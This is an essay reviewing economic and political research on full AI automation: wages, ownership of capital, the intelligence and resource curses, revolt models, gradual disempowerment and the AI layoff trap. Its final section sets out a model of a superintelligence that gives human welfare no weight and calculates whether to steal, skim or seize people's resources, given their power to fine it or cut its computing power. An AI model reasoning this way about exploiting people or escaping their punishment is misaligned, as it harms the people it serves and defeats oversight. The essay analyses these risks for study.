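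In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell is more hopeful about wages than Epoch AI, though he thinks they could fall to zero. He compares human workers to Italians, who earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. In the most straightforward model, he writes, wages would rise for the same reason once machines could do everything, but workers would receive a much smaller share of total income. However, Italians have a country of their own to live in, and no one can manufacture other workers on demand to compete with them.

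Even an unpaid worker could be a burden to a firm. In a June 2026 conversation with Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that firms will organise production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people can't read, so a human employee would slow everything down and introduce mistakes. Trammell agreed, and noted that unreliability now helps people keep jobs, because one unreliable step can ruin the whole product and a firm may therefore keep a person on for tasks an AI could nearly do.

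### Would people pay for human work?

Some customers may want a person even when a machine would do the job better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet human chess has become more popular since then, and hardly anyone follows games between computers. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, expects much of the economy to work like this. He argues that people will still want human lovers and will try to impress them with things no robot made. He also points out that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 per cent in 1810 to about 1 per cent two centuries later, as workers moved into better-paid jobs nobody in 1810 could have imagined.

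In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an experiment in which he and a colleague asked people to bid for art prints, some made by a person and some made with AI. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to an AI-made one, apparently because buyers felt that an AI could always make another. In earlier experiments, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that others, picked at random, would not be allowed to buy it. The buyers were anonymous, so they were not showing off.

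Imas thinks this taste for rare, personal things grows as people get richer. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. When AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people should have more money left for services such as teaching, therapy and cooking. Something similar happened when farm machinery made food cheap. Imas cites research that attributes over three quarters of the historical shift between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

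In his essay for Forethought, Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human work could be enough. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they consume and L is the amount of human work. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people can never provide more than one. But there is only so much human work to go round, while machine-made goods can multiply. Prices follow the satisfaction that a little more of each would bring, which is 10e^−K for the goods and e^−L for the work. If L stays at 1 while K rises from 1 to 5 and then to 10, the share of spending that goes to human workers rises from 9 per cent to 52 and then 99 per cent. By then everybody has so many machine-made goods that they will pay almost nothing for more, and the only thing left worth buying is a concert ticket.

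Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because people keep inventing new things to buy. In the conversation with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian economist of the distant past predicting the effects of automation. This economist might have reasoned that once everyone had all the yoghurt, yurts and horses they wanted, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people spent it on goods that no Mongolian of the time had heard of. The United States is vastly richer than medieval Mongolia, but according to Forethought, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 per cent of US national income.

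Imas replies that education, care, hospitality and other local services are a better group to look at than performers. These services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, and human contact is part of what their customers buy. But most of those customers have never been offered a machine that does the whole job well. A patient may like her nurse and still prefer a robot that makes fewer mistakes and comes at once. Imas acknowledges that, for most of these jobs, nobody has measured how much more people would pay to keep a human involved. He claims only that human services could remain a substantial part of the economy in rich countries, even if workers' overall share of income falls.

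Human services also take up the customer's time, and getting richer doesn't give people more of it. People may turn down a free ticket to a mediocre concert because they could spend the hour on something better. In Forethought's example, many passengers now prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber with a driver, and a rich passenger with that preference would not take the Uber at any price. Laws and customs reserve certain jobs for people, such as judge and juror, but Trammell told Patel that he expects these rules to fade, because societies that let AI do such work would outperform the others.

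Somebody also has to pay for human services. Suppose the owners of the machines spend 1 per cent of their total income of 10,000 on human work. Outsiders receive 100, then spend part of it on one another's services, which gives other outsiders an income too. But money goes back to the owners whenever an outsider buys something a machine made or rents land. If 30 per cent of outsiders' spending goes back to the owners, outsiders' total income settles at 100 divided by 0.3, or about 333. If the owners buy nothing from them, outsiders eventually run out of money, unless they have something else to sell or can do without the owners' goods.

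A wholly selfish owner might still want a human pianist, so this source of income doesn't depend on goodwill. But no particular person can count on it. If 10,000 owners were the only customers, each would have to support 800,000 people for everyone to have work, and they might spend most of the money on a few famous performers. This income also depends on the rich being human. Imas told Patel that he saw no reason why an AI with its own money and aims would prefer dealing with people.

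### Who owns the machines

People who cannot earn a living by working might live on what they own. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated, because the rich save more than other people and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future in which AI can do all the work.

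Their argument concerns how income from capital changes as people accumulate more of it. Suppose 100 machines earn their owners $10 each, or $1,000 in total. If every machine needs an operator, doubling the number of machines makes operators scarce and raises wages. The return on each machine might fall to $4, so the owners earn only $800 from all 200. In this case capital and labour are complements, and saving by the rich helps workers. But if the machines run themselves, the return might fall only to $9, and the owners' income rises to $1,800. Capital is then a substitute for labour, and the owners' share can keep growing.

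Capital and labour have mostly been complements so far. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, has stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Tabarrok argues that workers have little to fear because they kept their share of income through two centuries of automation. But that history does not show what full automation would do to their share, because, as Trammell told Patel, no good is yet fully automated. Even for American computers and electronics, about half of the income goes to workers along the supply chain.

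If the capital share did rise towards 100 per cent, incomes would become as unequal as ownership. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest Gini coefficient for income recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of shares in public companies, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

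Many people who do have wealth hold it in assets that would be of little use in an AI economy. Real estate, typically a home or a share of one, makes up about half of the assets of the poorer half of Americans. A cheap house is no use for making robots or computers, and the very rich won't want to live in it. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The pasture might become valuable as a site for solar panels, but much of a city house's value comes from being near other people and their jobs.

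Differences in saving would then widen the gap. An investor with $1 billion who earns 10 per cent a year and reinvests all of it would have $117 billion after 50 years. A saver with $100,000 who earns 7 per cent and spends half of that would have about $560,000. The saver would be more than five times as rich as before, but the investor's fortune would have grown from 10,000 times the saver's to about 210,000 times. In the past, heirs often squandered such fortunes, and the accumulation of capital raised other people's wages. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to get better at preventing heirs from squandering their wealth, and they think accumulating capital will stop raising wages.

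Rich investors can also buy stakes in private companies that ordinary savers can't. The share of American corporate capital held by private companies rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and some of the fastest growth happens before a company sells shares to the public. Trammell sounded less worried about this in the conversation with Patel. He expected the frictions that keep companies private to ease over time, which would help people who have savings to invest.

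People without savings have usually had to acquire them by working. Rudolf Laine, whose claims Tabarrok set out to rebut, expects AI that replaces labour to close off this route, even for the exceptionally talented. Talent is currently hard to buy because outstanding engineers are rare and hard to recognise, and many would rather pursue their own projects. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had far more money for most of its history, but it fell far behind SpaceX. If the best engineer were an AI, anyone with enough money could hire a thousand copies. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about company founders, who now build many of the biggest new fortunes. When AIs start the companies, those fortunes will go to whoever owns the AIs.

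The same problem exists between countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their many low-output workers far more productive. If factories no longer need workers, a large workforce gives investors no reason to build in a poor country. Natural resources would help some countries, but they account for only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Trammell and Patel conclude that, to a first approximation, each country's relative income per person would stay in proportion to the capital per person it started with.

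In the conversation with Patel, Trammell advised such countries to buy shares in the world's companies now, perhaps through a national investment fund. Whether this works depends on who ends up with the profits from AI. Imas contrasted electricity, which mostly enriched the businesses and households that used it, with social media, where the platforms kept most of the gains. A broad collection of ordinary shares would be enough if AI turns out like electricity, but if a few AI companies keep the profits, a country would need to own shares in those particular companies and would have to pick them in advance.

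### Must owners end up with everything?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise the capital share but doubts that it will reach 100 per cent. That would require either that people become worthless as workers or that capital keep growing faster than labour without limit. Capital grows only while new investment pays. Savers want perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year for postponing their spending, and they must also replace whatever wears out or becomes obsolete. The chips that run AI can lose 30 per cent of their value in a year because better ones keep arriving. For capital to keep growing, new machines would therefore have to return about 33 per cent a year, however many already existed. If the return dropped below that, the capital share would stop rising, perhaps at 70 or 80 per cent.

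Workers could do well in that case, because a smaller share of a much larger total can still be worth more. But they would not necessarily get more if capital accumulated more slowly. A robot that could build a copy of itself within a year would easily exceed Albrecht's 33 per cent, at least until land or energy ran short. If those shortages eventually stop capital from growing, the owners of land and energy receive much of the income, and wages can keep falling as they do in Epoch AI's formula. Albrecht's happier result requires that people remain useful for something machines can't supply cheaply.

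In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) objects that Albrecht is discussing how easily firms can replace workers with machines in a scenario that assumes they have already finished replacing them. Albrecht would answer that people must first live through decades in which labour still earns something. He particularly worries that taxing capital during those decades would discourage investment and so lower wages.

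Ordinary people might also need very little capital to live well. If robots can make more robots quickly, either the return on savings should be high or the price of most goods should be falling fast. At 30 per cent a year, $10,000 would grow to about $138,000 in ten years. Trammell told Patel that even without redistribution, a small amount of savings would rescue many people. TheZvi says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He thinks the better reason to worry about extreme inequality is that wealth turns into power.

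Thompson goes further in Stratechery, arguing that if AI can do every job, everyone can have everything they want and it hardly matters who owns the robots. That does not follow, because robots that could feed everyone would still feed only the people whose orders they filled. High returns don't help someone with nothing to invest, and a small investment may not be enough if the price of land, and therefore of food, rises faster than the investment grows.

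People with substantial savings would still have to keep them. TheZvi points out that Trammell and Patel assume, mostly implicitly, that people will keep owning nearly all the capital and that governments will enforce their claims to it. If AI systems are allowed to own property, the best investors will be AIs, and they would end up with almost everything, for the same mathematical reason that patient billionaires would pull ahead of ordinary savers. Thompson also finds it odd to imagine AI with such extraordinary abilities still obeying the property laws of 2025.

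TheZvi supports free markets in general, but he thinks people with no savings and no buyer for their work would starve unless someone gave them money. The economy would be so rich that a very small tax could keep all of them in comfort. He says these payments would be charity, even if a government made them, because the recipients would have nothing to offer in exchange.

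## Do states and firms still have reasons to look after people they do not need?

Governments spend heavily on people who are not asked to pay the money back, but even a selfish government may collect more in tax than it spends. Suppose a school place costs 100 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by 500. If the government taxes earnings at 30 per cent, it gets back 150, so a ruler who cared only about revenue would fund the place. Economists call this stake in the people's output an encompassing interest. Now suppose AI can do most of the work the pupil was going to do, and schooling adds only 200 to her earnings. The government gets back 60, so the same ruler would not fund the place, even though it would still raise her earnings by twice its cost.

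### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AGI would weaken incentives like this one throughout society. In their view, states and companies look after ordinary people because those people generate taxes and profits, and because they affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or threatening to revolt.

Companies would lose their reason to look after people before states did. Drago and Laine imagine that in 2030 a company can rent an AI that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. Most companies would first stop recruiting at the bottom, then wait for a recession or a bad quarter to justify layoffs. They would repeat this one level higher each time a better system came out, until only the top executives were left. A company that kept its staff out of loyalty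 would lose business to rivals that replaced theirs. Silicon Valley firms would also stop giving their engineers free meals and laundry, because they offer these perks to keep engineers from leaving for a competitor.

States would also lose a reason to look after people if their revenue stopped depending on workers. Schools, roads and honest courts make workers more productive, which raises tax revenue. If wages collapsed, governments would have to rely on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use AI, and spending on people would no longer bring in money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country. Drago and Laine suggest watching for budgets that look more like Norway's, where oil supplies about 30 per cent of revenue, or Saudi Arabia's, where it supplies 75 per cent.

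AI would weaken the second reason by replacing soldiers, police and officials. A government that did not need people to run or defend the country would have less to fear if they refused to cooperate.

The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of states that live on oil or mineral income to serve their citizens worse. Andrew Ng makes the same comparison in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*. The ruler of an oil-rich country can hire foreign contractors to pump the oil and spend the proceeds on security forces, so he has little reason to care whether the population is healthy or educated.

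### Do oil states neglect their citizens?

Researchers disagree about how strong the resource curse is, and some doubt that it exists. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. He also linked oil to the outbreak of violent conflict in poorer countries, under certain conditions.

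The best-known challenge is Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Earlier studies had mostly compared different countries over fairly short periods, so some lasting feature of a country might have explained both its reliance on oil and its dictatorship. For example, a badly run country with few other industries will look dependent on oil even if it produces little. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

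Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. A few large foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments across the developing world nationalised their oil industries. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries, but after 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the producers' rate. So Haber and Menaldo were right about most of the past two centuries, but for most of that time hardly any government relied on oil revenue.

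Evidence from countries with declining oil production points the same way. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose output had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the trend. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy protests became more common, as we would expect if oil money had kept rulers independent of their citizens.

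However, less democracy did not usually mean worse living conditions. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, compared countries that became resource-rich after 1950 with countries that stayed resource-poor. On average, the discoveries raised income per person and education and reduced infant mortality, while progress towards democracy stalled. This is a milder outcome than the neglect Drago and Laine expect, but an average can hide large differences in how people were treated in different countries.

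### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same autocrat since then. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money, it fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan African average.

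Eibl and Hertog (2023) argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that rulers with oil money share it when they face a mass movement that could overthrow them. Oil alone did not make Oman's rulers generous. In 1968 Sultan Said gave 75 per cent of his budget to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He thought schools bred rebellion, and he told British diplomats they had lost India by educating its people.

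A rebellion began in Oman's southern region of Dhofar in 1965. In 1968 the rebels became openly Marxist and set out to free the whole country. When another revolutionary group attacked the armed forces in the north in 1970, Qaboos and his British backers deposed his father, Sultan Said. Qaboos ordered new schools and clinics within days. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. He also spent heavily on the army, which had defeated the rebels by 1976. Oil income was growing so fast that he could pay for both the army and the schools, while a poorer government would have had to choose between them.

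Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern around the world. In oil-rich countries where a mass movement threatened to take over the central government, secondary-school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in similar countries without such a threat. Access to health care and education also became more equal. Separatist movements and movements in countries without oil had no consistent effect of this kind. Governments also responded to all these threats with more repression. The welfare effect held for left-wing movements, which demanded a share of the wealth, but not for the small number of religious and fascist ones.

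Oman's child mortality kept falling for decades after the rebels lost. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them would give opponents a cause to organise around. But that risk only deters a government that still has reason to fear organised opponents.

### Why frightened elites share

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses a model to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote, although this was likely to raise the elites' own taxes. In the model, the poor are a majority and can overthrow the elite whenever they try, but a revolt destroys part of the economy, usually so much that the poor would gain nothing. Occasionally conditions are better for a revolt, and the elite must then hand over money or extend the vote to prevent one.

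Suppose the economy produces 100 a year, of which the elite get 70 and the poor get 30, and both sides look ten years ahead. A revolt would cut output to 60 a year but give all of it to the poor, for a total of 600 over ten years. Taxes can transfer at most 40 a year, because above that the elite would move their wealth into activities the state can't tax.

If the poor can threaten a revolt every year, the elite can satisfy them by paying 30 a year. This brings the poor's total to 60, as much as they would get by revolting, and they can trust the elite to keep paying because the threat never goes away.

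If the poor can revolt only this year, the elite's promises are worth much less, since everyone knows the payments will stop once the danger has passed. Even with the largest possible payment, the poor would get 70 this year and 30 in each of the other nine, or 340 in total, so they would still revolt. Giving them the vote prevents this, because a poor majority can then tax the rich every year and receive 700. The elite keep 300, whereas they would lose everything in a revolt.

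A group that is always dangerous therefore gets payments, while a group that is only occasionally dangerous gets the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, responded with a welfare state rather than wider voting rights. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and its taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national output in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, although the First World War must account for some of the increase.

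Some evidence suggests that fear of revolution contributed to democratic reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany came before democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. But the spread of new ideas may explain this pattern as well as fear does. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably all contributed, especially to votes for women. They still think fear of revolution was the main reason poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

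### When revolts are likely to fail

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that every revolt succeeds. Drago and Laine expect AI to help governments detect nearly all serious threats, and they think cheap autonomous drones might make armed uprisings hopeless. *The benevolence of the butcher* points out that a robot army would also never change sides.

To include failed revolts in the example above, suppose that one leaves the poor with 10 a year and the elite with 70, and that the chance to revolt comes once in ten years. Over the decade, the poor can expect 300 if they stay quiet and receive nothing, and at most 340 if the elite make a single payment. The elite can expect 300 if they extend the vote.

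| Chance that a revolt succeeds | What the poor expect from revolting | What the elite expect from fighting | What the elite do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 | 0 | Extend the vote |
| 70% | 450 | 210 | Extend the vote |
| 50% | 350 | 350 | Fight |
| 45% | 325 | 385 | Pay 25 once |
| 30% | 250 | 490 | Nothing |

When a revolt has a 50 per cent chance of success, no single payment is large enough to prevent it, and the elite would rather fight than share power. Reducing the rebels' chances could therefore cause more violence before ending it. Once the chance of success falls below 40 per cent, the poor do better by staying quiet, so the elite have no reason to give them anything. AI could end the protection that the threat of revolt gives the poor without making revolt impossible, since just below that threshold almost two revolts in five would still succeed.

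Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but a small share can set it off.

If fear of revolt stops an elite from cancelling elections, automated force threatens people's existing right to vote as well as their chance of winning new rights. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that the elite can never take the vote back, arguing that it is hard to exclude people from politics once parties have formed. But their *Theory of Political Transitions* notes that Latin America has seen many military coups aimed specifically at reducing redistribution.

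### Democracies that were there before the oil

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials and little corruption, and it found oil decades later. The state invested much of the oil revenue in a fund that Drago and Laine value at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian.

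Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, looked for the same advantage in 12 developing countries. They compared each country with a weighted mix of countries that had been about as democratic before the oil shock but did not experience it. (India's comparison was mostly a mix of Japan and Costa Rica.) On average, the oil countries ended up about 8 per cent less democratic than their comparisons. Only India and Colombia had been highly democratic beforehand, and neither suffered a clear loss.

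Masi and Ricciuti measured changes from the year in which a country's oil discoveries peaked, when its government could expect to find less in future. They suggest that rulers then try harder to keep what is left for themselves, and that democratic institutions can stop them. Drago and Laine instead cite the study as evidence of what happens after countries discover oil.

Two countries are weak evidence for a general rule, and neither faced anything like AGI. The governments of India and Colombia still needed their citizens' work and taxes. Even Norway gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil.

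Elections give even selfish politicians a reason to look after people whose work nobody needs. Pensioners already benefit, because a retired person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. AI would not by itself remove that reason, which would disappear only if whoever controlled the police and the army, or the machines that had replaced them, could ignore election results.

### How AI differs from an oil field

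Many oil states had no working elections when the money arrived, but AGI would also reach countries where most adults can vote. This difference probably helps outsiders most. Voters could use their formal power to secure a share of AI wealth or control over the machines while the economy and the army still depended on them. If they waited until nobody needed them, they would have to rely on the elite to keep obeying the law.

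AI also differs from oil in that it does not run out. Saudi Arabia's rulers expect the world to buy less oil, so they are trying to develop other industries, which gives them a reason to educate people and let more of them work. A government living on AI income would have no such reason, and its citizens could not expect the recovery that Andersen and colleagues found after oil production fell.

Unlimited growth could give the poor more to gain from a revolt. Suppose AI raises the elite's income in the earlier example from 70 to 700 a year, while the poor still get 30. If a revolt again destroyed 40 per cent of the economy, the winners would share 438 a year. Revolt would then be worthwhile for the poor if its chance of success were above about 5 per cent, compared with 40 per cent before. The elite could also afford to pay them far more. Growth could therefore partly offset the advantage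 that surveillance and drones give the elite, provided that rebels could capture the machines in working order. If the owners could switch the machines off remotely, rebels would have much less to win.

A government can tax oil heavily because oil fields can't move, but an AI company can serve the same customers from data centres in another country. Drago and Laine worry that a state which taxed AI to support its citizens would fall behind states that did not. Land, power stations and finished data centres would be easier to tax than company profits, because owners can't move them quickly. In general, though, companies' ability to move hurts outsiders who depend on public spending, because it limits how much tax governments can collect.

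Many AI companies would be better for outsiders than one. Rival companies would find it harder to keep prices high, so people with some money would get more for it. A ruler would also find it harder to take control of all their income than to take control of the income of a single state oil company. Andersen and Ross found that oil held back democracy only after governments began to collect the profits themselves. But before then, foreign oil companies kept most of the money and did not share it with the citizens of those countries either. Drago and Laine also doubt that control of AI will be widely spread, and expect a few AI developers, their home governments, and the suppliers of chips, robots and energy to hold most of it.

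An oil state still needs many people. Workers run the wells and ports, officials administer the country, and soldiers guard the ruler, who must keep at least some of them content. Sultan Said of Oman had oil money and an army, but he still lost his throne to his son and the British officials he depended on. A ruler with automated soldiers and officials would depend on far fewer people, and those who controlled the machines could protect themselves without gaining anything for the rest of the population.

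## Does rivalry among the powerful help or hurt the weak?

A ruler with automated soldiers would still have to worry about other rulers, and a company with no human staff would still have competitors. Economists have usually thought that such rivalry helps people without power, because it gives them somebody else to turn to. Some recent writers on AI expect the opposite, because they think rivalry will put any firm or government at a disadvantage if it keeps looking after people who contribute nothing to it.

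Both predictions rest on the same mechanism. In Becker's theory of discrimination, an employer who pays extra to indulge a prejudice loses business to employers who don't. An employer who pays extra out of kindness also loses business to competitors who don't.

### Competition against kindness

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system or human group plotting to take it. They say economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people's labour and thought. They think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national output and consumers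 do about 70 per cent of the spending, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people.

Drago and Laine make a similar argument about incentives, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on what happens to those who resist. A company that has a person check every important decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide. Its human experts take years to train, while the rival can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power. Companies that employ people must also follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions, while few comparable rules apply to AI. Workers who expect AI to take over an occupation stop training for it, which makes people less useful even sooner. Governments face similar pressure, because a state that keeps people in charge of its defence and economic planning may fall behind one that doesn't. This can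 happen even if the people running firms and states aren't callous, because they lose their positions to people who are.

Rivalry between cultures used to protect people by putting a rough limit on how harmful a successful ideology could be. Ideologies have often harmed their believers, but one that ruined a whole community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. If AI systems can keep an ideology going without human believers, this limit no longer applies.

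In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay prosperous but direct less and less of what the economy does. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, and the dominant group might include no humans.

Governments could tax the AI economy and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only move the problem, since citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more hopeful. In *How to Count AIs*, they propose that AI systems run registered companies with identifiable human owners. Governments could tax these companies, and voters could ban them from critical industries or limit their size. But the companies would have money to spend on lobbying, so the proposal works only if voters act before that money has more influence than their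 votes.

Competition may take a long time to drive kind companies out of business. Austria's prejudiced employers survived for years, and a company with a popular brand or a valuable patent could also afford some kindness for a long time. But kindness could be much more expensive with advanced AI. If an AI does a job for a fifth of a person's salary, a firm that keeps all its staff has a payroll five times that of a rival that replaces its staff with AI, and few companies have profits large enough to cover the difference.

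### States that had to adapt

Competition between states raises the same concern on a larger scale. In *Anarchy as Architect*, MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2024) argue that it selects for competitive forms of state, whether or not they are good for the people who live under them. Early farming societies are a plausible example. Skeletons suggest that early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than foragers, but farming fed many more people per square kilometre, so farmers could push foragers off the land.

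*Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) describes how Europe's territorial states standardised things such as weights and measures. This helped their economies and went with a greater capacity to wage war, which gave them an advantage over other forms of political organisation, such as leagues of trading cities.

In the industrial age, competition between states often helped ordinary people, because states needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think that even autocratic governments had to invest in education, and that this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two generations later. But those benefits were a side effect of what made states strong at the time. If AI can make a state strong without educated citizens, competition will no longer favour states that educate them.

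Rivalry also speeds up the adoption of new technology. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted it faster when power was less concentrated, because leaders feared attack or coercion. A world with one dominant state would therefore probably adopt AI more slowly, but its rulers would not necessarily treat people better. *War, Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* questions the idea that war drives rulers to take more from their subjects. It argues that leaders also have competitors at home, so they try to collect as much as they can regardless of what happens abroad.

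### The layoff trap

Competition can even make firms replace more workers than their owners would like. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why firms would do this if they can all see that laid-off workers buy less.

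Suppose a worker costs 100 a year and an AI that does her job costs 30, so her employer saves 70 by replacing her. She makes up 30 of her lost income from other work or benefits. She would have spent half of the 70 she doesn't recover on her industry's products, so the industry's sales fall by 35. If seven equal firms share the market, her employer loses only 5 of those sales and its rivals lose the other 30. The employer therefore gains 65 by replacing her, while the industry gains only 35.

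In the model, each additional job is harder to hand over to AI than the last, so firms stop before replacing everyone. Putting these numbers into the formulas, with one of the paper's illustrative values for that difficulty, gives the following results.

| Number of firms | Share of workers replaced | Workers' income (100 before AI) | Rise in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 75.5 | 6.1 |
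| 2 | 52.5% | 63.3 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 65% | 54.5 | 1.6 |
| Very many | 70% | 51 | 0 |

More competition makes both workers and owners poorer. With very many firms, the owners end up no better off than if AI had never arrived. Each owner can foresee this, but a firm that held back from replacing workers with AI would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would also forgo the savings on wages. A promise by all the firms to hold back would fail, because each would gain by breaking it.

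Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income would not change the number of layoffs, because it would raise every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automated. A tax on profits would not change it either, because the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. A tax on each automated job would work if it equalled the harm to rivals, which is 30 in the example with seven firms. Those firms would then stop automating at 35 per cent.

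The result reverses if laid-off workers move into better-paid jobs. Automation then raises every firm's sales, and competing firms automate too slowly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is less likely, because laid-off workers have usually suffered large and lasting falls in income.

A single firm does the least harm to workers in this model, but that is a weak argument for monopoly. The basic version fixes each firm's output, so a monopolist can't sell less and charge more, as monopolists usually do. The single firm also holds back from replacing workers only because they are its customers. If a small group of owners bought everything from one another, as in *The benevolence of the butcher*, they would lose nothing when workers stopped spending. The 35 in the example would become zero, and even a monopolist would replace 70 per cent of its workers. The layoff trap therefore describes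 a period when firms still need to sell to ordinary people.

### Four ways to restrain a superintelligence

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) applies the logic of self-restraint to a much more dangerous party. He imagines an AI that is far more capable than any person and gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson considers four situations, each worse for people than the one before.

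In the mildest case, people can still punish the superintelligence, for example by fining it or cutting off its computing power. It gains most by stealing the zinc unpunished, less by buying it, and least by stealing it and being punished. So it will buy the zinc if it expects people to punish theft. They will do so only if they lose less by punishing the theft than by putting up with it. If people lose 50 from the theft but would lose 80 by shutting down a power grid to punish it, the superintelligence can predict that they will do nothing.

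Next, Thompson supposes that no government can punish it but that several equally strong superintelligences each control a territory, and people can move between them. This draws on Charles Tiebout's argument from 1956 that towns compete for residents, who can compare taxes and services and go elsewhere. The local superintelligence can seize everything, after which people leave, or it can skim, taking little enough that they stay. Let S be what it gets by seizing everything, T what it gets each year by skimming, and s what it still gets each year after people have left. Let d be the value it puts on a unit of goods next year compared with one now, so a patient superintelligence has a d close to 1. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − d). Seizing is worth S + ds/(1 − d). Skimming is at least as good when

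d(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is the extra amount it would gain today by seizing everything. The left-hand side measures the output it would lose later.

People can credibly threaten to leave only if a rival would take less from them. Thompson assumes one would, perhaps because it wants less zinc or is more benevolent. Selfish rivals might also take less to attract people, as employers bid for useful workers.

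In the third situation, people cannot leave, because one superintelligence is much stronger than the rest or because they all collude. The formula is the same, except that s is now what a superintelligence can take from people who have lost everything and have little reason to work. Mancur Olson used this reasoning to explain why a bandit who settles down and taxes the same villages every year leaves them enough to keep producing, since he has an encompassing interest in their output. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. It might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule so that people would feel safe enough to produce more.

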